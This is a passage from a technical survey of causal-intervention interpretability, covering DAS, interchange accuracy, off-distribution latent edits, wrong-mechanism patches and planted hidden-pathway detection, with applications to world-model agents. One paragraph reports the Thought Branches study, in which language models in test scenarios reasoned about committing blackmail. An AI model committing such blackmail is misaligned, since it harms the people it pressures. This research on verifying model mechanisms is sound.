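Testing on swaps not used in training helps guard against overfitting, but how well it works depends on how new the swaps are. Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps did well on new pairs of sentences but failed when those sentences also used names that had not appeared in training. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the order of any two names.

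For the nearer-object agent, testing on randomly held-out pairs from the same runs would therefore be a weak test. The researcher could instead learn the subspaces from distances of 1 to 5 in one room and test them on distances of 6 to 10 in another. A map that had memorised particular situations would fail there, while a subspace that encoded distance should still work. The researcher should first check that the unedited agent still goes to the nearer object in the new room. If it does not, a low IIA shows only that the explanation applies to a limited range of situations.

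Running the same procedure on an untrained network gives a baseline. An IIA of 90 per cent on a trained agent is much weaker evidence for an explanation if an untrained agent of the same size reaches 80 per cent. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random networks with 16 input numbers and found that it could not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result for large layers still calls for caution, since world models can have latent states with thousands of dimensions.

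These measures largely address the objection that the criterion is empty. A linear map that works in new situations and recovers little from an untrained network is unlikely to be just a lookup table, though other maps may work too.

### More than one explanation can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They wrote two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

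The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of mappings, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had fewer spare units. An agent that uses the same latent state for many tasks may likewise have fewer rival explanations for its decisions, but these networks are far too small to be good evidence of that.

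Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they locate the same algorithm. A difference in location matters less when explaining a choice. If the ball's distance can be swapped successfully in two different places, the agent still went to the ball because it was nearer. Explanations that propose different algorithms are a more serious problem, because they imply different reasons for the choice.

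The choice of variables can produce such a conflict by itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with logic gates, and the same can happen with distances. Suppose an agent's latent state contains the distance B and the difference C − B, and the actor reads only the difference. A simple linear map recovers B and C by adding the two numbers to get C. Changing B while holding C fixed then changes the difference, and the agent responds as the nearer-object model predicts. That model scores 100 per cent even though the actor never reads B. Requiring the map to be a rotation would exclude this one, because a rotation reads and writes each variable along the same direction. The explanation has some truth, since the difference depends on both distances, but we cannot tell from the swaps whether the actor compares the distances or an earlier part of the agent has already done so.

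Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not solve the problem, because many competing explanations are about equally simple. They suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states or justify leaving some out. They also discuss a more practical view, that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts what the network does and shows how to change it.

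When two models explain the same swaps, how much the difference between them matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Any account with a high IIA on similar swaps is enough to predict which edits will send the agent to the cube. But of the two models, only the nearer-object model predicts what the agent will do when both objects are on its right, so evidence that favours one over the other is useful there. The researcher can get that evidence by writing down both models and testing the swaps on which they disagree, although this cannot rule out a third model that nobody has thought of.

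## Is an edited latent state one the model could have reached?

Each swap in the nearer-object example joins part of one run's latent state to the rest of another's. The agent may never have produced that combination by itself, and its response to an unfamiliar state may reveal little about how it chooses in ordinary runs. Researchers therefore prefer edited states that are on-distribution. This can mean that the state lies close to states from ordinary runs, that its parts agree with one another, or that it describes a situation the environment allows.

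### Close, consistent and possible

Suppose the agent has tried the right branch, bumped into the box and come back to the fork. Its latent state records both the box and the bump. The researcher erases the box but leaves the memory of the bump. The edited state may be close to ordinary ones, because the agent often stands at the fork with no box on the right, and the bump is a small part of the state. But if only a box can stop the agent in that branch, the remembered bump contradicts the missing box, and the memory update may restore the box.

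Whether the situation is possible depends on the simulator. If someone can take a box away during an episode, the agent really can have bumped into a box that is no longer there. A model trained only on fixed boxes would still have learned that boxes stay put, so the edited state would be inconsistent by that model's standards even though the situation is possible. Other edits separate the three properties in different ways:

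| Edited state | Close to ordinary states | Consistent | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box erased, bump remembered, boxes fixed | Probably | No | No |
| Box in a color never used in training, recorded in both h and z | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Box overlapping the wall by a centimetre, recorded in both h and z | Probably | Yes | No |

A model can also reach an impossible state without any edit, for example when an imagined rollout drifts until two objects overlap. DreamerV3's actor learned from such rollouts, so it may have learned to act in states that never occur when the agent receives real images. A researcher checking whether an edited state is close to ordinary ones therefore has to say whether "ordinary" includes imagined states.

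### The coordinate-swap proof

Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost every shape the region of ordinary states could have, some swap produces a state outside it. For example, if a latent state consists of two numbers and ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the source (1, 0) and the base (0, 1) both lie on the disc's edge. Copying the source's first number into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. This pair is an extreme case. If ordinary states are spread evenly over the disc, about 9 per cent of swaps between random pairs land outside it.

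The general theorem, which holds in any number of dimensions, is that swaps always stay inside a region only if the region contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. For any such combination, some state in the region has the chosen first value, some state has the second, and so on. We can build the combination by starting with the first of these states and copying in the second value, then the third, and so on. If no swap leaves the region, every state along the way is inside it, including the last. A convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes, so some swaps will leave a ball or a tilted box.

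Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps along learned directions, which could line up with the sides of a tilted box. No choice of directions helps with a disc, because a disc looks the same from every angle. Similarly, swaps of whole subspaces always produce a state the model could reach only if every value inside the subspace can occur with every value outside it. The corridor doesn't meet this condition if the agent remembers a bump only when it also remembers a box.

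The theorem shows that at least one swap leaves the region, but most swaps may stay inside it. A swap only replaces some of the base state's coordinates with the source's, so it cannot move the base further than its distance from the source. Copying from a nearly identical twin run therefore keeps the edited state near one that the model produced.

### How far common edits diverge

Grant and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with three kinds of edit in language models. For mean-difference patches, they took 100 texts, edited the states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at four positions, and compared the edited states with the natural states they were meant to imitate. They also tested 1,000 states edited with Boundless DAS and 2,000 states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a state as a combination of a few features.

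In all three cases, the edited states differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other. The sparse autoencoder only had to reconstruct each state, so reconstruction can move a state away from the natural ones even when no feature is changed. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid, and their measurements do not show how far the same edits would move a world model's latent state.

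Edited states can diverge from natural ones even when interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is high. In an artificial task with ten classes, DAS trained only to produce the right behaviour reached an IIA of 0.997, and a version trained to keep edited states near natural ones reached 0.999. The first version's divergence along the relevant dimensions was 0.032, more than four times the second version's 0.007.

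### Four ways to measure distance

With s' for an edited state and s_1, s_2 and so on for ordinary ones, four measures are:

```
nearest neighbour      min_i ‖s' − s_i‖
Mahalanobis            √( (s' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s' − μ) )
local-PCA residual     min_i ‖(I − P_i)(s' − s_i)‖
earth mover's          min over pairings  (1/N) Σ_j ‖s'_j − s_m(j)‖
```

The simplest measure is the distance from the edited state to its nearest neighbour among ordinary states. Even ordinary states can be far apart in hundreds of dimensions, so the researcher should compare this distance with the distance from a new ordinary state to its nearest neighbour. The measure also treats every direction alike, so a change of 0.1 counts the same in a direction where states vary by 10 as in one where they never vary.

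Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the mean μ and covariance Σ of ordinary states. Suppose two represented quantities each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.0 and 4.5, because the second breaks the usual correlation. The measure works poorly when ordinary states form separate clusters. If states with a box cluster around +1 on some direction and states without one cluster around −1, a half-erased box at 0 can equal the overall mean and score zero, as if it were the most typical state. Measuring distance from the box-free cluster alone would show that the state is unusual for a scene without a box.

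*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software for studying reward models, which score text for training language models. The software includes a Mahalanobis check that flags patched states far from ordinary ones. Nadaf's experiments test other parts of the software, so they don't show how reliable the check is, and Nadaf doesn't adapt it to world models.

A local-PCA residual suits curved regions of ordinary states. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which points vary most. The researcher uses it to fit a flat patch to the neighbours of each ordinary state, with P_i as the projection onto that patch, and measures the edited state's perpendicular distance from it. Grant and colleagues keep enough directions to cover 95 per cent of the local variation. The residual does not measure movement along the patch. If ordinary speeds run from 0 to 5 along a straight line, an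 edited speed of 50 on the same line has a residual of zero.

*MANCE* (2026) uses similar local directions to constrain edits. Its hypothesis is that, of two edits that change the target concept equally, the one that stays within the natural region preserves other concepts better. If so, in the corridor, an edit along the directions in which ordinary states vary should disturb the agent's represented speed or position less than an unrestricted edit that removes the box equally well.

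Earth mover's distance, which Grant and colleagues used for their main comparison, is the smallest average distance that a collection of edited states would have to move to match a collection of ordinary ones. Because it is an average, it can be small even when a few edits are bad. If 99 states match perfectly and one is 10 units away, the distance is only 0.1. It also doesn't depend on which run each state belongs to. Edits that shuffled ordinary states among the runs would score zero, even if every agent now had a state that described a corridor other than its own.

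All four measures test whether the edited state is close to ordinary states, not whether the situation it describes is possible. They also work poorly on DreamerV3's discrete code z. Changing one variable's category adds the same amount to the squared straight-line distance whether the new combination of categories is common or has never occurred.

### Comparing with the native counterfactual

Researchers can give a world model an observation of the changed situation and compare the latent state it reaches with the edited one. Before testing any small patch on their two-disc model, Liu and Chen gave the model an observation with the requested velocity and checked that it predicted the right motion. They then added the full difference between the two latent states to the original state, which should reproduce the native counterfactual. It did so within numerical tolerance in all 1,536 tests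 on new models. If a smaller patch then failed, it could not be because the model was unable to represent the new situation.

Chen and Liu also tested whether a four-dimensional patch makes the state respond to further changes as the native counterfactual does. For each state, they calculated how tiny changes to its 192 numbers would alter the predicted positions and velocities over the next eight steps. They then found the directions with the largest effects and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely these matched the corresponding directions at the native counterfactual.

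The patch improved the match in all three models. In two models the gain was between 0.082 and 0.098, but in the third it was only 0.004 when the discs never touched and 0.006 when the edit changed their future contacts. A patch can therefore bring a model's predictions close to the requested future while leaving the state's sensitivity to further changes largely unchanged. The experiment had no actor, so it does not show whether an agent would choose differently at the patched state than at the native one.

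In the corridor example, the researcher has to choose which changed situation to show the model. If the box was never there, the agent has no memory of a bump and may have taken a different path to the fork. If someone removed the box after the bump, the agent can still remember the bump. These situations give different native counterfactuals, and an edit that matches one may not match the other. Either situation may also be rare in training, so the native counterfactual is not always close to ordinary states. The native counterfactual also varies with the model's random draws, so several native runs give a better reference than one.

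### Comparing the prior and posterior at the next step

The researcher can also let the model take one more step and compare its prior with its posterior. A large divergence means the new image conflicts with what the edited memory predicted. Suppose one part of the code records only whether there is a box. After the researcher erases the box, the prior gives a 10 per cent chance of a box. If the new image shows a box and the posterior raises the probability to 95 per cent, the divergence is about 2 nats. If the image shows an empty branch and the posterior lowers it to 5 per cent, the divergence is about 0.02 nats.

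The first result does not show that the edited state was impossible, because the edit removed a box that is really in the corridor, so the real image was bound to contradict it. A fairer test takes the next image from an otherwise identical run without the box. This test is still not very informative if the box's location is out of view in both runs.

Researchers have used this divergence to detect changes in the environment. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) starts from the observation that training makes DreamerV2's prior and posterior agree on familiar transitions, so a later disagreement may signal something new. Applying the same test to latent edits is a proposal. In DreamerV3, training does not push the divergence below 1 nat, so a value above zero is not necessarily a fault.

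Even without an edit, the latent states a world model predicts can differ from those it infers from images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured this difference in three world models. They had each model predict future latent states from a sequence of random actions, then computed the R² between those predictions and the states the model inferred from the real observations. The table gives the R² ten steps ahead in CartPole, averaged over four training runs.

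| World model | Physical state as input | Images as input |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% |

With images as input, an unedited DreamerV3 state would therefore often fail a strict version of this test over ten steps. A one-step test should usually be easier to pass. The random actions may also have taken the agent into situations its own policy would avoid, and then the gap would be smaller in its ordinary runs. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found larger errors at high speeds, so the best baseline is an unedited run at a similar speed, measured over the same number of steps.

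Part of the gap may arise because the prior and posterior receive different information. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the image-based DreamerV3 the true velocities, its score fell to 37.9 per cent. They suggest this may be partly because only the posterior received the velocities. A researcher who supplies edited information to only one of the two could create a similar mismatch, even if the represented situation is possible.

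### Decoding the state and encoding it again

The decoder offers another check. The researcher turns the edited state (h', z') into an image, passes that image to the encoder along with h', and compares the resulting posterior with z':

```
decode     x̂' ~ p(x | h', z')
encode     q(z | h', x̂')
compare    how probable is z' under q?
```

If z' encodes an empty branch but h' encodes a visible box, the image may show a faint box, and the posterior may then assign z' a low probability. The researcher can also check the image for impossible scenes, such as a box halfway through a wall.

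Yao and colleagues tried the first half of this on DreamerV3, decoding edited states and comparing the images with real ones. The full round trip is a proposed consistency test, and the researcher would first have to measure how much ordinary states change on the same trip.

A successful round trip would leave some contradictions undetected. The image at the fork doesn't show the box or the earlier bump, so it cannot reveal that the two records disagree. The encoder also receives h', so an error in h' can affect both the image and its interpretation. Encoding a whole decoded sequence from a fresh memory would test more, though errors would build up. MuZero needs a different check because it has no image decoder.

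To check facts that are out of view, the researcher can train one probe for the box and another for the bump, then see whether the edited pair of readings ever occurs in ordinary runs. This would catch the contradiction in the bump example, but only because the researcher thought to look for it.

### When an impossible state is useful

Sometimes only an impossible state can distinguish two explanations. Suppose the ball and the cube always stand 10 steps apart, with the agent between them, so its distances to the ball (B) and the cube (C) add up to 10. In ordinary runs, an agent that goes to the ball when B is less than C behaves exactly like one that goes to the ball when B is less than 5. If B is 4 and the researcher lowers C in the latent state from 6 to 3, the distances no longer add up to 10, so the first agent should go to the cube and the second to the ball.

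Interventions in Pearl's sense are designed to break such correlations. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) applies the idea to latent variables, using equations that remove the past's influence on any variable under intervention. On this view, an intervention that removes only the box should leave the memory of the bump in place. Requiring every edited state to be typical would rule out many of the experiments that can separate correlated causes.

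Grant and colleagues also accept that unfamiliar states can be useful, and point out that some methods create them deliberately to test a proposed mechanism. Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim the researcher wants to support. A recurrent state-space model (RSSM) can still run on a state it could never reach, so the result is a fact about the network. That result explains an ordinary choice only if the network computes the choice in the same way, and training does not ensure this for states it never produced.

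Experiments on written reasoning suggest that unnatural edits can also make a cause look weaker than it is. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied language models that reason in text before deciding whether to commit blackmail or report wrongdoing in test scenarios. Replacing a sentence of the reasoning with a handwritten one, or with one from another model or context, usually had little effect on the decision. Replacement sentences that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The models often ignored or quickly overwrote the unnatural sentences. These experiments edited text rather than latent states, but a world model that receives new images can also overwrite an edit that conflicts with them.

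A researcher who has to break a correlation can keep the break small. In the room with the ball and cube, lowering C from 6 to 3 makes the distances add up to 7 instead of 10. If the researcher instead starts with B at 4.8 and C at 5.2, lowering C to 4.7 is enough to separate the two explanations, and the distances still add up to 9.5. This assumes that the agent represents distances precisely enough to register the difference, and that the latent state contains both distances. If one distance always determines the other, the model could store just one of them, leaving no separate record of C to edit.

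## Can an edit give the right answer through the wrong mechanism?

An edited state's similarity to the states seen in training is not a reliable guide to whether the result is sound. Grant and colleagues therefore classify the differences between edited and ordinary states by their effect on later computation. A difference is harmless if it does not affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary states never use.

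### Differences that later computation ignores

Suppose the next layer of a network multiplies the state by a matrix of weights, W. Some changes to the state cancel out in that multiplication. If the layer uses only the sum of two numbers, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 has no effect on its output, however strange the new state is. Such changes make up the null space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the definition to any later computation ψ, over a set X of states:

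```
N(W)     = { v : W v = 0 }
N(ψ, X)  = { v : ψ(s + v) = ψ(s) for every s in X }
```

In a world-model agent, the choice of ψ depends on how much behaviour the researcher wants to explain. If ψ is DreamerV3's actor, the null space contains every change that leaves the next action's probabilities the same. But the memory update also uses the state, so such a change can still alter a later action. A researcher who wants to explain more than one action therefore has to include the memory updates in ψ.

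Whether an unnatural combination of values is a problem also depends on the claim under test. Suppose the actor responds only to whether a certain number is positive, and a swap pairs a value of 0.5 with other values that normally occur only alongside 3. The agent has never produced that combination, but it acts the same way because 0.5 and 3 are both positive. The swap doesn't undermine the claim that the number's sign controls the choice, though it could undermine a claim about how some intermediate layer uses the number's size.

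### A right turn through a unit that is normally off

Grant and colleagues give a small network in which a patch succeeds for the wrong reason. Here its two classes stand for right and left turns. The state has four numbers, a to d, and feeds three units:

```
unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)
score  = unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3      (right if above 0, otherwise left)
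```

Only four states occur in ordinary runs, two for each action. The researcher subtracts the average left state from the average right state and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each left state.

| State | a, b, c, d | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Right B | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Right |
| Left A | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |
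| Left B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| Left A, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Right |
| Left B, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Right |

The patch works both times, so a researcher who recorded only actions would report complete success. In Left B, the patch works through unit 1, which also produces ordinary right turns. In Left A, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is off in every ordinary state, so that result doesn't explain why the agent normally turns right.

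The same patch can also cause trouble that appears only in other situations. Grant and colleagues add a third output, which here can stand for stopping, and a separate signal v, such as a low-battery warning:

```
right = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
left  = 0.25
stop  = unit 3 + v − 1
```

The agent takes the action with the highest score and chooses right when right and left tie. In any ordinary state, it stops only if v exceeds a threshold of at least 1.25. With unit 3 at 0.5, the patched Left A makes the agent stop when v exceeds 0.75. If v stayed below 0.75 in every test run, the patch would always seem to produce a normal right turn. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and they recommend testing edits in varied contexts because nobody can test every context.

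### Patching through a dormant direction

Subspace patches can create such a pathway by combining two unrelated directions, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed. For a patch along one direction to change the output, the two runs must differ along that direction, and later computation must respond to it. One direction can satisfy both conditions even if neither of its parts does:

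```
v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2
```

The disconnected part differs between the runs but can't affect the output, because it lies in the null space of what follows. The dormant part could affect the output but has the same value in both runs. Patching along v reads the difference from the disconnected part and writes some of it into the dormant part.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. From an input x, it computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, which gives x. Take a run with x = 1 and patch the sum of its first two hidden values to match a run with x = 5. The sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each of those two values. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the network's record of the input. But the third value, the only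 one that normally carries the input to the output, is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, using the earlier recipient-prediction task, which the model solves partly by tracking the order of the names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for name order among the 3,072 hidden units of one feed-forward layer. The next matrix maps those units to 768 numbers, so its null space contains at least three quarters of the dimensions. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, and how often the answer changed. A removal above 100 per cent means that the average preference reversed.

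| Patch | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction of the feed-forward layer had a far larger effect than copying the whole layer, and most of that effect disappeared when the null-space part was removed. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction carries name order and that the patch created the feed-forward pathway. In the corridor, the equivalent warning sign would be if patching a few dimensions of h turned the agent right but copying all of h from a run without a box did not.

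### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, accept the algebra in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) and expect such cases to be common, but they reject the word "illusion". Ordinary inputs make a network's hidden values vary in many directions, and some of that variation will fall in the null space of the next layer. A genuine representation can therefore overlap with the null space, so losing some of the effect when that part is removed is weak evidence that the representation isn't genuine.

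Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the copying network. Its third hidden value is the genuine carrier, but the part of that direction outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the part to length 1 would increase the loss, but patching along the rescaled direction gives an output of 5, the full effect, which weakens their example. The deceptive direction also passes after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer. This network is therefore too simple to show whether the test can distinguish the genuine direction from the deceptive one.

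Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that the other measure can show a large effect when the model's output has barely changed: a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure by arguing that several parts of a model often share a job, so three parts with effects of this size would together change the answer. They had also run an experiment on remembered facts, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction need only encode "give the other run's answer", and would probably fail on any other pair.

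The two groups disagree partly about what the patch is meant to show. A successful patch supports the claim that a direction can control the output, whichever pathway it uses, but if the patch created that pathway, it is no evidence that the information in that direction caused the model's ordinary answer. It was harder to settle how often successful patches create their own pathways, because nobody had an independent record of which ones used a real model's normal mechanism.

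### Planting hidden pathways

Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) obtained such a record by building the hidden pathways themselves. (They are not the Liu and Chen of the two-disc experiments.) They used four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chose "he" or "she" after a phrase about, say, a king, and in the other it chose "is" or "are" to agree with a noun.

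In each configuration they planted 24 units in a layer after the one they would edit. Each unit measures the layer's input x along a direction u and stays off below a threshold:

```
activity  = max(0, u·x − b)
b         = largest u·x on any test sentence + a small margin
```

No test sentence can switch on the planted units, so the model's ordinary answers stay the same. An edit can switch them on, and half of the units were designed to push the model towards one of the two answers. To classify a successful edit, the researchers reran it with the planted pathways turned off. If the answer changed back, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran 928 configurations and 1,405,500 edits, including whole-state copies, differences of means and DAS.

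The planted pathways were of four kinds. The first used new units that wrote directly to the output. The second drove a single existing unit beyond its normal range, and the third did this to 64 existing units at once. The fourth spread its effect over 128 existing units and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

### Distance fails, and clamping works for some pathways

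Two of the distance measures described earlier, distance to the nearest neighbour and the local-PCA residual, were poor at picking out the wrong-mechanism successes, though they should have done well if unnatural states were the problem. The researchers scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to ordinary states than the genuine ones were. According to the paper, this is likely because a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

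Mahalanobis distance did better in some cases and worse in others. So did a procedure that Grant and colleagues had proposed, which scored between 0.23 and 0.87. It takes the part of the edit that points away from nearby ordinary states, adds it to other ordinary states, and classifies it as harmless if their outputs stay the same. Nadaf's software combines Mahalanobis distance with effect size, and labels a distant patch pernicious if its effect is large. That rule would flag a genuine edit that had to move the state a long way, and would miss an edit that stayed close but got the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

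Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen propose testing what happens after the edit instead. They record the range of every later feed-forward unit in ordinary runs that give the same answer as the edited run, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeat the edited run with every unit clamped to its range, layer by layer, and measure how much of the decision is lost. With M for the score of one answer minus the score of the other, their Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) is:

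```
HPC = max(0, sign(M) × (M − M_clamped)) / median |M| in ordinary runs
```

If M is 4 after the edit and 1 after clamping, and the median M in ordinary runs is 3, HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. Abnormal activity therefore added as much to the edited run's margin as the entire median margin in ordinary runs. In the small network above, unit 3 is always 0 in ordinary right turns. Clamping it to 0 makes the patched Left A turn left again, while the patched Left B still turns right, so the test classifies both correctly.

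The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two tasks. The last column shows results for a variant that first projects each layer's activity onto nearby ordinary activity, then clamps it.

| Planted pathway | Local-PCA distance | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing unit | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
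| 64 existing units | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 units, all in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores show that clamping can work, but not how well it would work on a real hidden pathway. For new units, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how the researchers defined a wrong-mechanism success. The in-range pathways are the harder test. On these, clamping scored 0.94 for GPT-2 on agreement but 0.54 on pronouns, and between 0.39 and 0.70 for the larger models. Projection raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen on agreement, but no method worked reliably for Qwen on pronouns.

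The scores are also less stable than they appear from the averages. Clamping scored 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-2's pronouns on the three easier kinds of pathway when the researchers pooled the edits from all configurations. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, clamping's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways because it searches for any direction that produces the required answer. When the researchers trained it on the pronoun task with one of the three easier kinds of pathway present, the planted pathways accounted for most of the decision in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes. In the agreement task, where the model's own signal is strong, the figure was at most about 7 per cent for GPT-2 but reached 76 per cent for Qwen. High interchange intervention accuracy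 (IIA) is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier pathway exists.

### Unmodified models

Planting pathways in a model cannot show how often they occur naturally, so the researchers ran the clamping test on the original models and counted the successful edits with an HPC above 1. For whole-state copies, differences of means and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen. Successful edits made with these methods therefore seldom depended on abnormal activity that the test can detect.

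A more restricted search gave a different result. The researchers barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the directions in which the states vary most, so any success had to use other directions. In Pythia-6.9B, where they barred the original direction and only the most variable one, DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and HPC never exceeded 1. The normal signal probably extended into the remaining directions. In Qwen's agreement task, HPC exceeded 1 in 49 of 154 successes, and in 47 of 155 when the researchers barred four of the most variable directions. These shares of about 30 per cent come from one restricted search on one model, and all the cases involved edits at the final word. The paper calls these cases candidates because there is no record of the true mechanism and later layers may react to clamping in ways that inflate the score.

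The low figures are more reassuring for some kinds of pathway than for others. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when single units left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Naturally occurring pathways of the second kind could therefore be common and go undetected.

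### Remedies

Copying both h and z from a real run is the safest option, because the model produced that state itself and no hidden pathway can open at that step. But copying the whole state cannot show which part of it mattered, and copying only part of it brings back some of the risk, even between closely matched runs.

Another option is to move the edited state to the nearest natural state. In their small network, Grant and colleagues project the patched Left A onto the line between the two ordinary right-turning states, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 switches off and the score falls to 0, so the agent turns left. They take this as confirmation that the patch had worked only by leaving the natural region. But the patched Left B, which used a normal unit, projects to the same point and also turns left. That point is the average of two ordinary states and never occurs. Projection can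 therefore undo a valid edit if the region it projects onto is too simple.

The counterfactual latent loss instead changes how DAS learns its subspaces. For each swap, the researcher collects natural states in which the variables have the values that the swap should produce, and averages them to get a target s_CL. Training then penalises edited states s' that differ from the target:

```
L_CL  = ½ ‖s' − s_CL‖² − ½ cos(s', s_CL)
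total = L_DAS + ε L_CL
```

Grant and colleagues found that small values of ε brought edited states closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering IIA. In artificial tasks, a version restricted to the relevant subspaces also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 trained alignments, those with smaller divergence did better on new classes (R² = 0.73). But the loss reduces every kind of divergence, not just the pernicious kind. Distance identified wrong-mechanism successes poorly in the planted models, so bringing the states closer does not guarantee the right mechanism. The target can also be misleading, since the average right-turning state in the small network produces a left turn.

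Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen penalise unnatural activity in later layers instead of in the edited state. They tested this only on GPT-2. On the pronoun task with the three easier kinds of pathway, the penalty lowered DAS's success rate from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent, but cut the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies. When the search excluded the genuine direction, the penalty made DAS succeed less often, but 92 to 100 per cent of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

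### What would change in a recurrent world model

All of this evidence comes from language models and small synthetic networks. No comparable test seems to exist for a world-model agent. We cannot assume the language-model figures apply to such agents, because a recurrent state-space model (RSSM) feeds each state into the next.

A unit's normal range would have to depend on the step, because an imagined rollout drifts away from the states that the model infers from images even without an edit. Ranges taken only from real observations will make ordinary drift ten steps into a rollout look like a hidden pathway, while ranges that include every step of every rollout may be too wide to reveal one. A fairer comparison is with unedited rollouts at the same step, with the same actions.

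Clamping would also have to cover the memory update at every step, since a patch can leave all units within range at first and push them outside it later. Each clamp changes the next state, so its errors can build up. The researcher would need to clamp unedited rollouts in the same way to measure how much of the decision clamping alone removes. For DreamerV3, the decision could be measured as the difference in log probability between a left and a right turn. For PlaNet, it would be the difference between the predicted returns, and an abnormal reward prediction in a single imagined branch could reverse it.

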